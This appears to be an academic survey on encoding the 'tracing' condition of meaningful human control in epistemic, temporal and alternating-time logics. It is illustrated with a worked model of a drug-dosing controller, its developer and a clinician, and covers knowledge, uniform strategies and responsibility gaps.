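# Encoding human knowledge and traceable responsibility in epistemic and temporal logic for human-AI systems

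## The tracing condition and the logical ideas needed to state it

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people remain in control of, and morally responsible for, what an autonomous system does. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the non-governmental organisation Article 36, and from there to the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Writers on self-driving cars, surgical robots and medical diagnosis have since adopted it, although it still has no definition that everyone accepts.

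Much of the later work builds on the philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which sets two necessary conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who builds or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may hold them answerable for it.

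The tracing condition is largely a claim about who knows what, and when. Epistemic logic deals with knowledge, temporal logic with statements whose truth changes over time, and logics of agency with what people can bring about. A suitable combination of these logics can express the condition as a formula, which a computer program can test against a model of a particular system and the people around it. Writing the formula requires several choices that the English wording leaves open.

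### The condition and its origin

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system's actions be traceable to a proper moral understanding in at least one human being. That person must belong to the system's design history or to its context of use, as someone who designs, programs, operates or deploys it, and must meet two clauses:

- (a) The person "understands or is in the position to understand" the system's capabilities and the effects that its use may have in the world.
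- (b) The person also grasps, or is well placed to grasp, that other people may rightly blame them, or respond morally in some other way, for what the system does, given their own role in it.

Clause (a) can be demanding. For the military case, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a list from Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a general would need to know its range and accuracy, its ability to comply with humanitarian law in that particular place, whether the mission calls for closer supervision, whether staff could switch the weapon off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have trained. Clause (b) can fail because people who rely on computers for their decisions may come to feel less responsible for the results, and a legal duty does not by itself restore that feeling.

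Both clauses come from a theory of ordinary action. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Tracing comes from the second requirement, called the ownership condition. A person makes a decision mechanism her own by seeing that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of those effects, and by basing both views appropriately on her evidence. For example, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept that others will hold her, rather than the coin, accountable for the outcome.

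Clauses (a) and (b) repeat the parts about effects and moral reactions almost unchanged. The part about evidence has no clause of its own, though the word "proper" in "proper moral understanding" may be meant to cover it. This matters for a formal version because a developer who happens to guess correctly that a system will fail has a true belief about it, but few people would call that understanding.

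The name "tracing" comes from another idea in the same literature. A drunk driver who causes a serious accident may be unable to respond to anything at that moment. We still hold him responsible because his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink, which he made knowing that he would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

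The driver's case involves one person acting at two different times, whereas autonomous systems involve many people, with machines between them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with airliners, whose collision-avoidance systems steer the aircraft in emergencies but allow the pilot to override them. A pilot should check beforehand whether the cockpit will let him do what he may have to do, and if he doesn't, a later collision can be traced back to that failure. But he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did his part and the fault is theirs, the collision is traced back to them instead.

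Tracing can also fail to find a responsible person. Suppose that the programmers of a weapon are well aware of its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the military commanders will take the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate it. Nobody intends any misuse. The programmers meet only clause (a) and the commanders only clause (b), so no single person meets both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the tracing condition fails and that there is arguably a responsibility gap, in which harm may follow for which nobody can properly answer.

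The same thing can happen in a hospital where a controller sets the dose a patient receives from a drug pump. The developer knows that the controller handles some patients badly but regards dosing as the clinician's business. The clinician accepts responsibility for the dose but believes the controller works better than it does. This example involves only two people and one device, so it is small enough to model completely.

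### What a formal version must settle

A formal model begins with a list of agents, so the modeller must first decide who belongs to the chain, meaning the people who design, program, deploy and operate the system, in the order in which they act. The definition lists activities, and the airliner example adds inspectors and mechanics. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to turn the philosophy into properties that engineers can design for, and they ask how to define the relevant human in a given circumstance. If the modeller leaves the test engineer off the list, a system that would have met the tracing condition may fail it.

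It is also unclear what exactly the person must know. Knowing "the possible effects" of the dosing controller might mean knowing only that an overdose can happen, or knowing the exact circumstances in which one will. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, include practical skill as well as theoretical knowledge, and hold that a person is more meaningfully in control the more of both they have. Under clause (b), the person must know a norm. No logic can derive who may legitimately blame whom from a pump's behaviour, so the modeller has to supply that as a fact about each role.

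The tracing condition mentions design history and context of use but does not say by when someone must have the relevant understanding. The drunk driver's understanding counts because he had it before he drank, but it is unclear whether a developer's understanding counts if it comes from discovering the fault a week after the overdose. Timing matters more for systems that keep learning. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that nobody can predict precisely how such systems will behave over time, and what a developer understood at release may no longer fit the system in use. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) restates both conditions for AI agents that act with some independence, and calls them demanding in ways that the first formulations did not anticipate.

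The 2018 text requires at least one human to satisfy both clauses "at the same time". Santoni de Sio and colleagues repeat this requirement but then recommend a scoring table that does not enforce it. The table scores four aspects on a six-point scale: whether people exert operational control, whether a human is involved, how well that human can understand and use the system, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. For each aspect, the table takes the highest score that any person achieves, and the lowest of these four results is the final score. If this rule is applied literally to the weapon, the programmers supply a high score for understanding the system and the commanders supply one for moral awareness. If the other two aspects also score well, the system passes even though nobody is in a position to answer for it. This result is probably unintended. In a logic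 the difference is hard to overlook, because "someone knows both things" and "someone knows the one and someone knows the other" are different formulas.

Neither clause requires the power to act. A clinician who understands the controller perfectly and accepts that she is answerable satisfies the condition as written, even if she has no way to stop the pump. This fits poorly with the condition's stated purpose, which is to ensure that there are always individuals along the chain who are "capable and motivated" to prevent unwanted outcomes. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues include a separate property that a person's responsibility should be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. Whoever writes the formula therefore has to choose between the two clauses as written and a stronger version that adds the power to prevent harm.

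### Knowledge

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) introduces decisions under imperfect information with a simple game. Alice holds two straws, one long and one short, so that Bob sees only the tips. The long straw is either on the left or on the right. These two situations are indistinguishable for Bob, meaning that nothing he has observed tells them apart.

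Epistemic logic uses this relation to define knowledge. The formula K_i φ, "agent i knows φ", is true in a situation exactly when φ is true in every situation that i cannot distinguish from it. Bob knows that one of the straws is long, since that is true in both situations. He does not know that the left one is long, even if it is. Alice knows where the long straw is, and she also knows that Bob does not. To express this, the knowledge operator is applied to a formula that already contains one, which is useful when one person has to consider what another knows.

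The definition fits the tracing condition quite well in two respects. First, an agent can know only what is true, because no situation is distinguishable from itself, and a lucky guess does not count as knowledge, because the guesser cannot rule out the alternatives. This partly captures Fischer and Ravizza's demand for evidence. Second, an agent knows everything that follows from what she has observed, even if she has never thought it through. This plainly overstates what people know, but the clauses require only that someone understand or be "in the position to understand", and K_i is closer to the second.

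### Time

Temporal logic adds operators that move a statement forward in time. For the dosing controller the ones in the table go a long way.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ is true at the next step | X alarm: the alarm sounds at the next step |
| F φ | φ is true at some future step | F check: somebody checks the dose sooner or later |
| G φ | φ is true at every future step | G ¬overdose: no overdose ever happens |
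| EF φ | φ is true at some point on at least one possible future | EF overdose: an overdose can still happen |

The operators X, F and G belong to linear temporal logic, which describes a single course of events. *VeriPlan* (2025), which presents a tool for checking plans written by language models, lists three typical uses of that logic: to state that one event must come before another, that an event must eventually happen, or that an event must never happen. EF comes from computation tree logic, in which the future branches. Claims about possible effects need branching because an overdose can be possible without being inevitable.

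When a formula contains both knowledge and time, the order of the operators changes the meaning. K_clinician EF overdose is true if the clinician knows now that an overdose is possible. EF K_clinician overdose is true if, in some possible future, an overdose happens and she knows of it when it does, even if she has no forewarning now.

### Strategies

A strategy is a plan for what an agent does in each situation that may arise. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ is true when the group A has a strategy that guarantees φ whatever everyone else does. Naumov and Tao take their example from the American Minuteman II missiles. The President must first authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are twelve feet apart so that neither officer can turn both. Either officer alone has a strategy that guarantees no launch, which is not to turn the key. None of the three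 people alone has a strategy that guarantees a launch, but all three together do.

An agent can have this kind of power without knowing how to use it. Suppose that Bob, in the straw example, wants the short straw. Wherever Alice has put it, some move gets it for him, so he has a winning strategy in the sense of ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩. But he cannot tell which move that is, and Naumov and Tao find it unacceptable to blame him for drawing the wrong straw. The usual remedy is to admit only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in all situations that the agent cannot distinguish. Bob's uniform strategies are "left" and "right", and neither guarantees the short straw. Logicians say that an agent knows how to achieve something when one strategy works in every situation she considers possible. Knowing only that some strategy would work is much weaker. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*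 (2019) gives a medical example: doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but if they do not know how, we should excuse them.

### Model checking

A formula can be evaluated only against a model of the device it is meant to describe. In model checking, the user describes the system as a finite set of states with transitions between them and writes the desired property in temporal logic, and a program checks whether the property holds. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) credits the technique to Clarke and Emerson and to Queille and Sifakis. Some versions of model checking also handle knowledge and strategies, if the model records which states each agent can tell apart and which actions each agent has.

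The missile procedure is small enough to check by hand, using a method that Naumov and Tao define for any decision tree. To test whether officer A can guarantee that no launch ever happens, written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬launch, the method starts with the set of endings without a launch: either the President refuses, or the President authorises and at least one key is not turned. It then repeatedly adds every state in which A has an action that leads only to states already in the set, whatever the others do. It first adds the state just after authorisation, because A can prevent a launch by leaving her key alone. It then adds the starting state, because every transition from there leads either to a refusal or to the state just after authorisation. The formula is therefore true in the starting state. For the opposite goal, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F launch, the method starts with the single ending in which the missiles are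 launched and adds no other states, because B may not turn his key even if A turns hers.

The program does the same on models far too large to check by hand. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes how Webster and colleagues formalized requirements for human pilots from the British Rules of the Air and checked that the software controlling a pilotless aircraft met them. Because a model checker explores every state, it finds rare sequences of events that a test flight might miss. However, some models have too many states to search, and the result applies only to the model. If the model gives the clinician a warning light that the real pump lacks, the program will output that she knows something she does not.

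### Which parts have published encodings

Existing work treats the combination of power and knowledge most directly. Naumov and Tao's work covers it, as does *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), which defines a group as responsible for an event if, at some point leading up to it, the group had a strategy that would have avoided the event from every state compatible with what it knew. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) has an operator for cases where something happened and no agent is responsible for it. It also considers whether anyone is responsible for that gap in responsibility, such as a manager who assigned the tasks badly.

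Another family of logics, the stit logics (short for "seeing to it that"), starts from actions that people actually take. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) separates what an agent knows before choosing, what she knows given her own choice, what she knows once everyone's choices are out, and what she knows how to do, which partly settles the question of dates. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) adds belief, duty and intention, and *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) uses a similar language to separate causal, informational and motivational responsibility. These logics come nearest to clause (b), since they have operators for both knowledge and obligation. But knowing what one ought to do is different from knowing that others may legitimately react to what a machine has done.

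As of October 2026, no published logic appears to encode the whole tracing condition, including both clauses, a single person who meets both, and a chain of people over time. Some of the ongoing work on putting meaningful human control into practice addresses the companion condition. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) addresses how a car can identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons.

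The closest formal work to the tracing condition, *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), uses causal models and information theory instead of epistemic or temporal logic. It states four axioms for holding individuals accountable in groups of humans and AI agents: an agent's responsibility requires a causal contribution; it cannot exceed what that agent could predict; at least one agent must bear more than trivial responsibility for every type of outcome; and the agents' shares must add up to the whole. The paper proves that, within its model, no assignment of responsibility satisfies all four axioms once the AI agents' autonomy passes a computable threshold and humans and AI agents influence one another in a loop. The limit on prediction resembles clause (a), and the demand for at least one responsible agent resembles the tracing condition's "at least one human". Nothing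 in the axioms corresponds to clause (b). The tracing condition does not require the shares to add up, so the impossibility result does not apply to it without further argument.

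## Building a model of the people, the AI system and what each can know

Questions about both what agents know and what they can bring about are usually modelled with a concurrent game structure. At every state each agent chooses an action, and these actions together determine the next state. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, adds one indistinguishability relation per agent. Malvone (2024), in *Formal Modeling, Specification, and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, gives nearly the same definition but also marks an initial state.

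*Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) gives a five-state model of two driverless cars, red and blue, that meet at a crossing. Each can go forward or stop. If both go, they crash, and if both stop, nothing changes. If only one goes, the other can follow safely at the next step. Neither car can tell the first state from the one in which only the other car has gone.

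### The dosing controller in full

The controller has two modes, A and B, and after training it is one of two types. Type x doses correctly in mode A and overdoses the patient in mode B. Type y does the reverse. The developer, d, knows the controller's type and either labels the device or stays silent. The clinician, c, then picks a mode.

The model has 15 states. It starts at the root r, before training. At sx and sy the type exists but the developer has not yet acted. At lx and ly the device has a label giving its type, and at ux and uy it has no label. The other eight states are outcomes. Each takes its name from the state before it and the chosen mode, so uxB is the result of choosing mode B on an unlabelled device of type x.

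The developer and the clinician are agents, but the model needs a third player. Jamroga's transitions are deterministic, so a state and a combination of actions lead to exactly one next state. Since r has two successors, some player's action must determine which one follows. Training is therefore a move by the environment, a player that stands for everything outside the two people.

Every player must have at least one action at every state, so a player with nothing to decide gets the single action "wait". The table lists the real choices. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) similarly uses a forced "skip" to make the players take turns in a game where a runner crosses a network while a demon deletes its connections.

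| State | Who chooses | Choices and next states |
|---|---|---|
| r | environment (training) | x → sx; y → sy |
| sx | developer | label → lx; silence → ux |
| sy | developer | label → ly; silence → uy |
| lx | clinician | A → lxA; B → lxB (harm) |
| ly | clinician | A → lyA (harm); B → lyB |
| ux | clinician | A → uxA; B → uxB (harm) |
| uy | clinician | A → uyA (harm); B → uyB |

At an outcome everybody waits and the state repeats for ever, because temporal operators need futures that do not stop.

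Each proposition is a list of the states where it is true. The proposition harm is true at lxB, lyA, uxB and uyA. The proposition type_x is true at sx, lx, ux and the four outcomes that follow them, and type_y is true at the corresponding y states.

The last part of the model is the set of indistinguishability relations. The clinician cannot tell sx from sy, or ux from uy, but he can tell all other states apart. The developer can tell all states apart. Both people see how the treatment ends, so both can distinguish the outcomes. Jamroga also requires that states which look alike to an agent offer that agent the same actions, since the agent could otherwise use the available actions to tell them apart. The dosing model meets this requirement because the clinician can only wait at sx and sy, and he can pick A or B at both ux and uy.

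These links determine what each person knows. At ux, K_c type_x is false, because type_x is false at uy. But K_c EF harm is true at ux, since an overdose is possible from both states. So the clinician knows that the pump can harm the patient but not which mode would do it. The developer knows the type at every state after training.

The model must also record that the clinician knows he is answerable for the dose, while the developer does not think that she is. The developer is mistaken, and representing her mistake requires a separate belief operator, such as the one in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*. If the proposition "d is answerable" is true at all 15 states, it is true in every state the developer considers possible, so she knows it. Copying the whole tree, making the proposition false throughout the copy, and linking each state to its copy for the developer only removes this knowledge.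 However, that takes 30 states and makes her uncertain rather than mistaken.

The dosing model uses a simpler method. For each person i, it includes a proposition aware_i, which means that i understands that others may rightly hold i answerable. The proposition aware_c is true at all 15 states, and aware_d is true at none. The modeller has to establish both facts by other means, such as interviews, because nothing else in the model implies them.

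### Deriving the links from local states

Drawing the links by hand can introduce mistakes. Interpreted systems, the other common format, derive them from the agents' local states. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* describes the construction. Each agent has a set of local states, the environment has its own set of states, and a global state combines one local state for each agent with one state of the environment. Two global states are indistinguishable to an agent exactly when its local state is the same in both.

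The clinician's local state could consist of a clock and whatever the pump's screen shows. At sx and sy the clock reads 1 and the screen is blank. At ux and uy the clock reads 2 and the screen shows no label, while at lx and ly the screen shows "x" or "y". The two links follow from these local states, so nobody has to draw them. Without the clock, the blank screen would also link sx and sy to r, and the clinician would not know whether training had finished. Drawing the links by hand relies on the same assumption about timing but leaves it unstated.

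The modeller still has to decide what goes into a local state. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives a rule of thumb, which is to include the local information that the agent may use when deciding how to act. If the pump shows its type on a service page that clinicians never open, a modeller following this rule would probably leave that page out of their local states.

What an agent knows also depends on which courses of events, or runs, the model contains. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) explains that knowledge cannot be determined from one run alone, because it depends on how that run relates to all possible runs. In Moses's illustration, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and he receives it at time 2. If messages always arrive in one step, Alice knows at time 2 that he has it. If messages can get lost, she does not know, even though the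 events in this run are the same.

### Moments, histories and choices

Seeing-to-it-that logic uses a tree of moments. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) defines the tree as one that may branch towards the future but not the past, and a history as one complete course of events through it. The dosing tree has eight histories, one for each outcome.

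In such a tree, a choice divides the histories that pass through a moment into groups. Four histories pass through sx, and the developer's choice divides them into the two that run through lx and the two that run through ux. The clinician has no choice yet, so for him all four form one group. At r, all the histories form one group for each person, yet the tree still branches. Since a branch can occur without anybody choosing it, these models need no extra player to represent training.

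Each formula is true or false at a moment paired with a history. At ux, "harm comes next" is true on the history that ends in uxB and false on the one that ends in uxA. A state in a game structure represents only that both continuations are possible.

*Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* draws the indistinguishability links between these pairs as well. When the clinician picks mode B at ux, he cannot rule out that he is picking mode B at uy, but he can rule out that he is picking mode A. A link between whole moments cannot express this, because it would leave him ignorant of his own choice. Links between pairs can also describe people who really do not know which action they are taking, such as a nurse who presses a mislabelled mode button.

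The three formats overlap a good deal. Moses shows that every system of runs corresponds to a structure with explicit links in which the same formulas about knowledge are true. The models in *Stit Semantics* include the layout of concurrent game structures. Interpreted systems suit a modeller who has the device's software and message logs, because those already contain the local states. Concurrent game structures suit questions about what somebody could have guaranteed, and moment-history trees suit questions about what somebody did in the actual course of events.

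### The AI system as agent or environment

Jamroga lists many features that writers ascribe to agents, such as autonomy, goals and rationality, but finds only the ability to act both essential and commonly accepted. Although the dosing controller acts on the patient, it has no choices left to make once training has fixed its type and the clinician has picked a mode, so the model can treat it as part of the environment.

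In *Logic Column 19* (2007), a survey of model checking for time and knowledge, the environment has local states and a protocol, just as the agents do. A protocol is a rule that maps each local state to the permitted actions. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) uses the environment's protocol for whatever the agents do not determine, such as delivery times and outside inputs. The result of training also fits here, because the agents do not determine it. The environment can also hold information that the agents lack, as *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (2014) notes. In the dosing model, the environment holds the controller's type, which the clinician cannot see at ux.

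A controller that adjusted doses by itself during treatment would need its own moves, so the modeller might make it a named agent. It would then have an indistinguishability relation, and formulas about what it knows would be true or false. Moses ascribes knowledge entirely from outside, so even a bed lamp's switch, when off, "knows" that the lamp is not lit. A controller would therefore easily satisfy a formula stating that some agent knows the type. The tracing condition requires a human being, so the formula should range over only the developer and the clinician.

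Whether the controller is a named agent or part of the environment also affects formulas about power. A named controller can belong to the group A in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ, in which case its cooperation counts as part of the group's power. If the controller is part of the environment, the formula holds only if the group can ensure φ whatever the controller does.

The move at r needs similar care. The example assumes that the developer can't control which type results from training. If she had picked the training data knowing which type it would produce, r would be her choice and she would have brought the type about.

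### People who act before operation begins

A smaller model could start when the clinician picks up the pump, with lx, ly, ux and uy as possible starting points. It would describe his situation equally well but leave out the developer's decision. Yazdanpanah and colleagues assess responsibility for a past event by going back through the states that led to it and asking who could have avoided it at each one. In the smaller model, that search would stop at the clinician, even if the developer's silence was the main cause of the overdose.

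*Stit Semantics* gives an example in which one person acts before the others. A bomb squad has to defuse two linked bombs. Ethan goes first and tries to secure the detonators. He may secure both, only the first, only the second, or neither. The radio then fails, and Luther and Benji must each cut a wire at the same time. The right pair of wires depends on what Ethan secured. The tree has one moment for Ethan's attempt, four for its possible results and sixteen for the consequences. Luther and Benji have no choice to make at the first moment and cannot tell the next four apart, much as the clinician cannot tell ux from uy.

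An early actor's usual behaviour can matter as much as the actions available to her. In one of Moses's examples, agents in a network pass on any number larger than those they have already sent. After waiting long enough without another message, the receiving agent knows that no larger number exists. The clinician can learn from silence in the same way. Suppose the developer has promised to label every controller of type y and always keeps her promise. Then uy never occurs, and the clinician knows from a missing label that the type is x. In a concurrent game structure, the modeller has to delete uy to get this result, because K_c covers all the states linked to the present one, including unreachable ones. The dosing model assumes no such promise, so the clinician learns nothing from a missing label.

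### Memory

The definitions so far give an agent no memory beyond what the present state contains. The alternative is perfect recall, under which an agent compares whole sequences of states. In Malvone's version, an agent cannot distinguish two sequences when they have the same length and, at every step, the agent cannot tell the state in one from the state in the other.

Jamroga describes a doctor whose patient has symptoms that fit two diseases. She can order a blood test, and while she looks at the result she knows which disease it is. Afterwards the model returns to the state before the test. A doctor with perfect recall still knows which disease it is, but one without memory is as uncertain as before. In the dosing model the two definitions give the same results, because nobody in it loses sight of something they have observed. The results would differ if the label vanished from the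 screen at a change of shift.

Model checking takes far more computation when agents have perfect recall, and people forget. Moses points out that an agent can remember one particular fact with a single extra bit in its local state. For the change of shift, the modeller could add a note to the clinician's records of which label he saw. The memory is then a visible part of the model, and a reader can ask whether hospitals keep such notes.

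### Whether seeing the label counts as understanding it

Because the clinician sees the label at lx, he counts in the model as knowing that mode B would cause an overdose, even if the label is a batch code that means nothing to him.

The modeller has two ways to represent a clinician who sees the code without understanding it. Linking lx to ly is quick and removes his knowledge of the type, but it also means that he cannot tell the two codes apart, which is false, and could not follow an instruction to use mode A for one code and mode B for the other. It is more accurate to add states in which the same code stands for the opposite type, and link lx to the one where its code appears on a device of type y. He then knows which code the device carries but not which mode is safe.

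Evidence about such links is hard to get. Jamroga notes that modellers usually write from the viewpoint of an observer who sees the entire system, while Yazdanpanah and colleagues warn that whoever is reasoning about agents cannot always see their internal states. Behaviour can provide some evidence. Moses proves that if a fact must hold whenever an agent performs an action, and the agent's local state determines whether it performs that action, then the agent must know the fact when it acts. Suppose that clinicians pick mode B only on devices of type y, even when the devices have no label. If this is more than luck, they must have some way to tell the type, and the link between ux and uy is wrong. Knowledge in the model may still differ from a real person's understanding, which affects how to judge a finished check.

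### What one wrong link does

The table shows whether the clinician knows that the controller is of type x when it is, with and without a label. Each row after the first changes one link.

| Clinician's links | K_c type_x at lx | K_c type_x at ux |
|---|---|---|
| as specified | true | false |
| ux–uy missing | true | true |
| lx–ly added | false | false |
| lx–ux added | false | false |
| sx–sy missing | true | false without memory, true with perfect recall |

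The missing link between ux and uy causes the most serious error. In the correct model, nobody at ux both knows the type and is aware of being answerable, because the developer lacks the awareness and the clinician doesn't know the type. Without the link, the clinician has both, so the responsibility gap disappears from the model. If he then picks mode B, he appears to have knowingly overdosed the patient.

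A modeller who wants to show that the clinician may overlook the label can easily make the mistake of adding a link between lx and ux. Indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, so if lx looks like ux and ux looks like uy, then lx must look like uy. This link makes the label useless on every device of type x, even when the clinician reads it. To represent an overlooked label properly, the modeller needs separate states in which the label is present but the clinician has not noticed it.

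The bomb squad example shows the same effect on a judgment about a person. In one version, Luther does not know what Ethan managed to do, cuts the red wire and sets off a bomb. In the other, he has found out what Ethan did and cuts the same wire because he secretly works for the terrorists. Both versions have the same tree and actions. They differ only in Luther's links, which determine whether he set off the bomb knowingly.

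The last row of the table is the hardest error to notice, because the link between ux and uy is still in place. If the model leaves out memory, the clinician knows the type at sx but has forgotten it by ux. With perfect recall he still knows it at ux, because he could tell the two courses of events apart one step earlier. The rule requiring the same actions in states that look alike does not catch this error or any other in the table. *Stit Semantics* catches it by requiring that if an agent cannot tell two situations apart now, she could not tell apart the situations just before them. A tree in which ux looks like uy but sx does not look like sy breaks this condition, so the modeller would have to correct it before evaluating any formula.

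## Expressing the ability to knowingly ensure an outcome in alternating-time epistemic logic

The device is of type x at both lx and ux, and in both the clinician can avoid an overdose by picking mode A. At lx he knows that A is the mode to pick, but at ux he does not. If the power to prevent harm has to be one he can knowingly use, a formula for it should therefore be true at lx and false at ux.

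Jamroga distinguishes three properties that robots on a rescue mission in a burning house may have: they can rescue everybody, they know that they can, and they know how. At ux the clinician can avoid an overdose and knows that he can, but he doesn't know how. Logicians needed several attempts to find a formula that distinguishes knowing that one can from knowing how.

### Strategies without knowledge

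Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a language for claims about what agents can bring about. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, interpret it over concurrent game structures without indistinguishability links. An ATL formula has one of these forms:

- a proposition p, a negation ¬φ or a disjunction φ ∨ ψ
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X φ or ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G φ
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (φ U ψ), where φ U ψ means that ψ becomes true at some point and φ stays true until then

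F φ is short for "true U φ". Every temporal operator must come directly after a group operator.

A strategy for one agent assigns an available action to every finite sequence of states. Suppose each member of A adopts a strategy, and call the combination S_A. The set out(q, S_A) contains every infinite path from state q that can still occur, given that the other players may do anything. On a path λ, λ[i] is the state reached after i steps, so λ[0] is q itself. With "q ⊨ φ" for "φ is true at q", the truth conditions are:

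- q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X φ if there is an S_A such that λ[1] ⊨ φ for every λ in out(q, S_A).
- q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G φ if there is an S_A such that λ[i] ⊨ φ for every λ in out(q, S_A) and every i ≥ 0.
- q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (φ U ψ) if there is an S_A such that every λ in out(q, S_A) has some i ≥ 0 with λ[i] ⊨ ψ, and λ[j] ⊨ φ for all j < i.

When A contains every player, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F φ is true if at least one path reaches φ, so it means the same as EF φ. When A is empty, the formula requires every path to reach φ.

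Alur and colleagues describe the evaluation as a game in which a protagonist picks the actions of A in each round, and an antagonist then picks everybody else's. The order matters because one side's inability to ensure an outcome does not mean the other side can prevent it. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003) point out in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* that if two people each throw a die, neither can ensure that the numbers match or that they differ. Similarly, the developer's inability to prevent an overdose does not imply that somebody else can force one.

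Let "safe" be short for ¬harm. In the dosing model, ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe is true at ux, where mode A works, and at uy, where mode B works. But ⟨⟨d⟩⟩ X safe is false at both states, because the developer can only wait while the clinician picks a mode.

### Adding knowledge

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge add indistinguishability relations to the models and knowledge operators to the language. They call the result alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL). Besides K_a for a single agent, the language has two operators for group knowledge.

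The new language can express communication. If K_a φ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F K_b φ is true for every φ, then a can pass on to b whatever a knows. At sx, ⟨⟨d⟩⟩ X K_c type_x is true because the developer can tell the clinician the controller's type in one step by labelling the device. But the formula is also true at ux, where she can only wait and the clinician learns the type from the outcome of the treatment, which may be an overdose. To express that the developer can warn him, a modeller has to require that he knows the type before he picks a mode.

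The ATEL formula K_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe, which seems to express that the clinician knows how to keep the patient safe, is true at ux even though he lacks that knowledge there. It is true at ux if ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe is true at both ux and uy, the two states he cannot tell apart. Mode A keeps the patient safe at ux but harms the patient at uy, and mode B does the reverse. The formula is therefore true because each state has a safe action, but the clinician does not know how to be safe because no single action is safe in both.

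The trouble lies in the order of "knows" and "there is". Naming the actions makes this visible, as in ATEL-A, a variant of ATEL described by Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*. Write ⟨⟨c: mode A⟩⟩ X safe for "if c picks mode A, the next state is safe". The clinician then satisfies only the first of these formulas at ux:

- K_c (⟨⟨c: mode A⟩⟩ X safe ∨ ⟨⟨c: mode B⟩⟩ X safe)
- K_c ⟨⟨c: mode A⟩⟩ X safe ∨ K_c ⟨⟨c: mode B⟩⟩ X safe

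Philosophers call the knowledge in the upper formula *de dicto* and the knowledge in the lower one *de re*. At lx he satisfies both. The lower formula is a good definition of knowing how for a goal one step away, but it doesn't extend to longer plans, in which the right action may depend on what the agent sees along the way.

### Uniform strategies

ATEL has another fault when a strategy covers several steps. At the root r, before training, the formula ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ G safe is true in ATEL, which means that the clinician has a strategy that never leads to an overdose. The strategy is to pick mode A on every device of type x and mode B on every device of type y, labelled or not. The clinician could not carry it out, because he would have to act differently at ux and uy, which he cannot tell apart.

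Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate the same fault with a robber who does not know the code of a safe and goes to jail if he types a wrong one. In ATEL, he is able to open the safe, because "type whatever the code is" counts as a strategy. Putting a knowledge operator before the ability operator does not fix this, because he also knows that this strategy exists.

Pierre-Yves Schobbens and Jamroga and van der Hoek therefore admit only uniform strategies. In the simplest version, which ignores memory, a strategy s_a maps single states to actions, and it is uniform if

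q ~a q′ implies s_a(q) = s_a(q′),

where q ~a q′ means that a cannot distinguish q from q′. A strategy for a group is uniform if each member's part is.

Uniformity presupposes that an agent has the same actions available in states it cannot tell apart. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge proposed an ATEL formula for this condition, but Ågotnes shows that the formula does not correspond to it, so checking the model directly is safer.

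With uniform strategies, ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ G safe becomes false at r. If the developer stays silent, the clinician must treat both types alike, and each mode harms the patient on one of them. But ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe is still true at ux, because "always pick mode A" is a uniform strategy that leads from ux to a safe state. Requiring uniformity makes no difference for a goal one step away, since any action at a single state belongs to some uniform strategy.

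After training, ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ G safe is true at sx, because "always pick mode A" works from there whatever the developer does, and it is true at sy because of mode B. Oddly, then, the clinician cannot avoid an overdose before training but can afterwards, although he has learned nothing about the type in between. Jamroga and Ågotnes find the same with their robber, who becomes able to open the safe by waiting until the banker has set the code.

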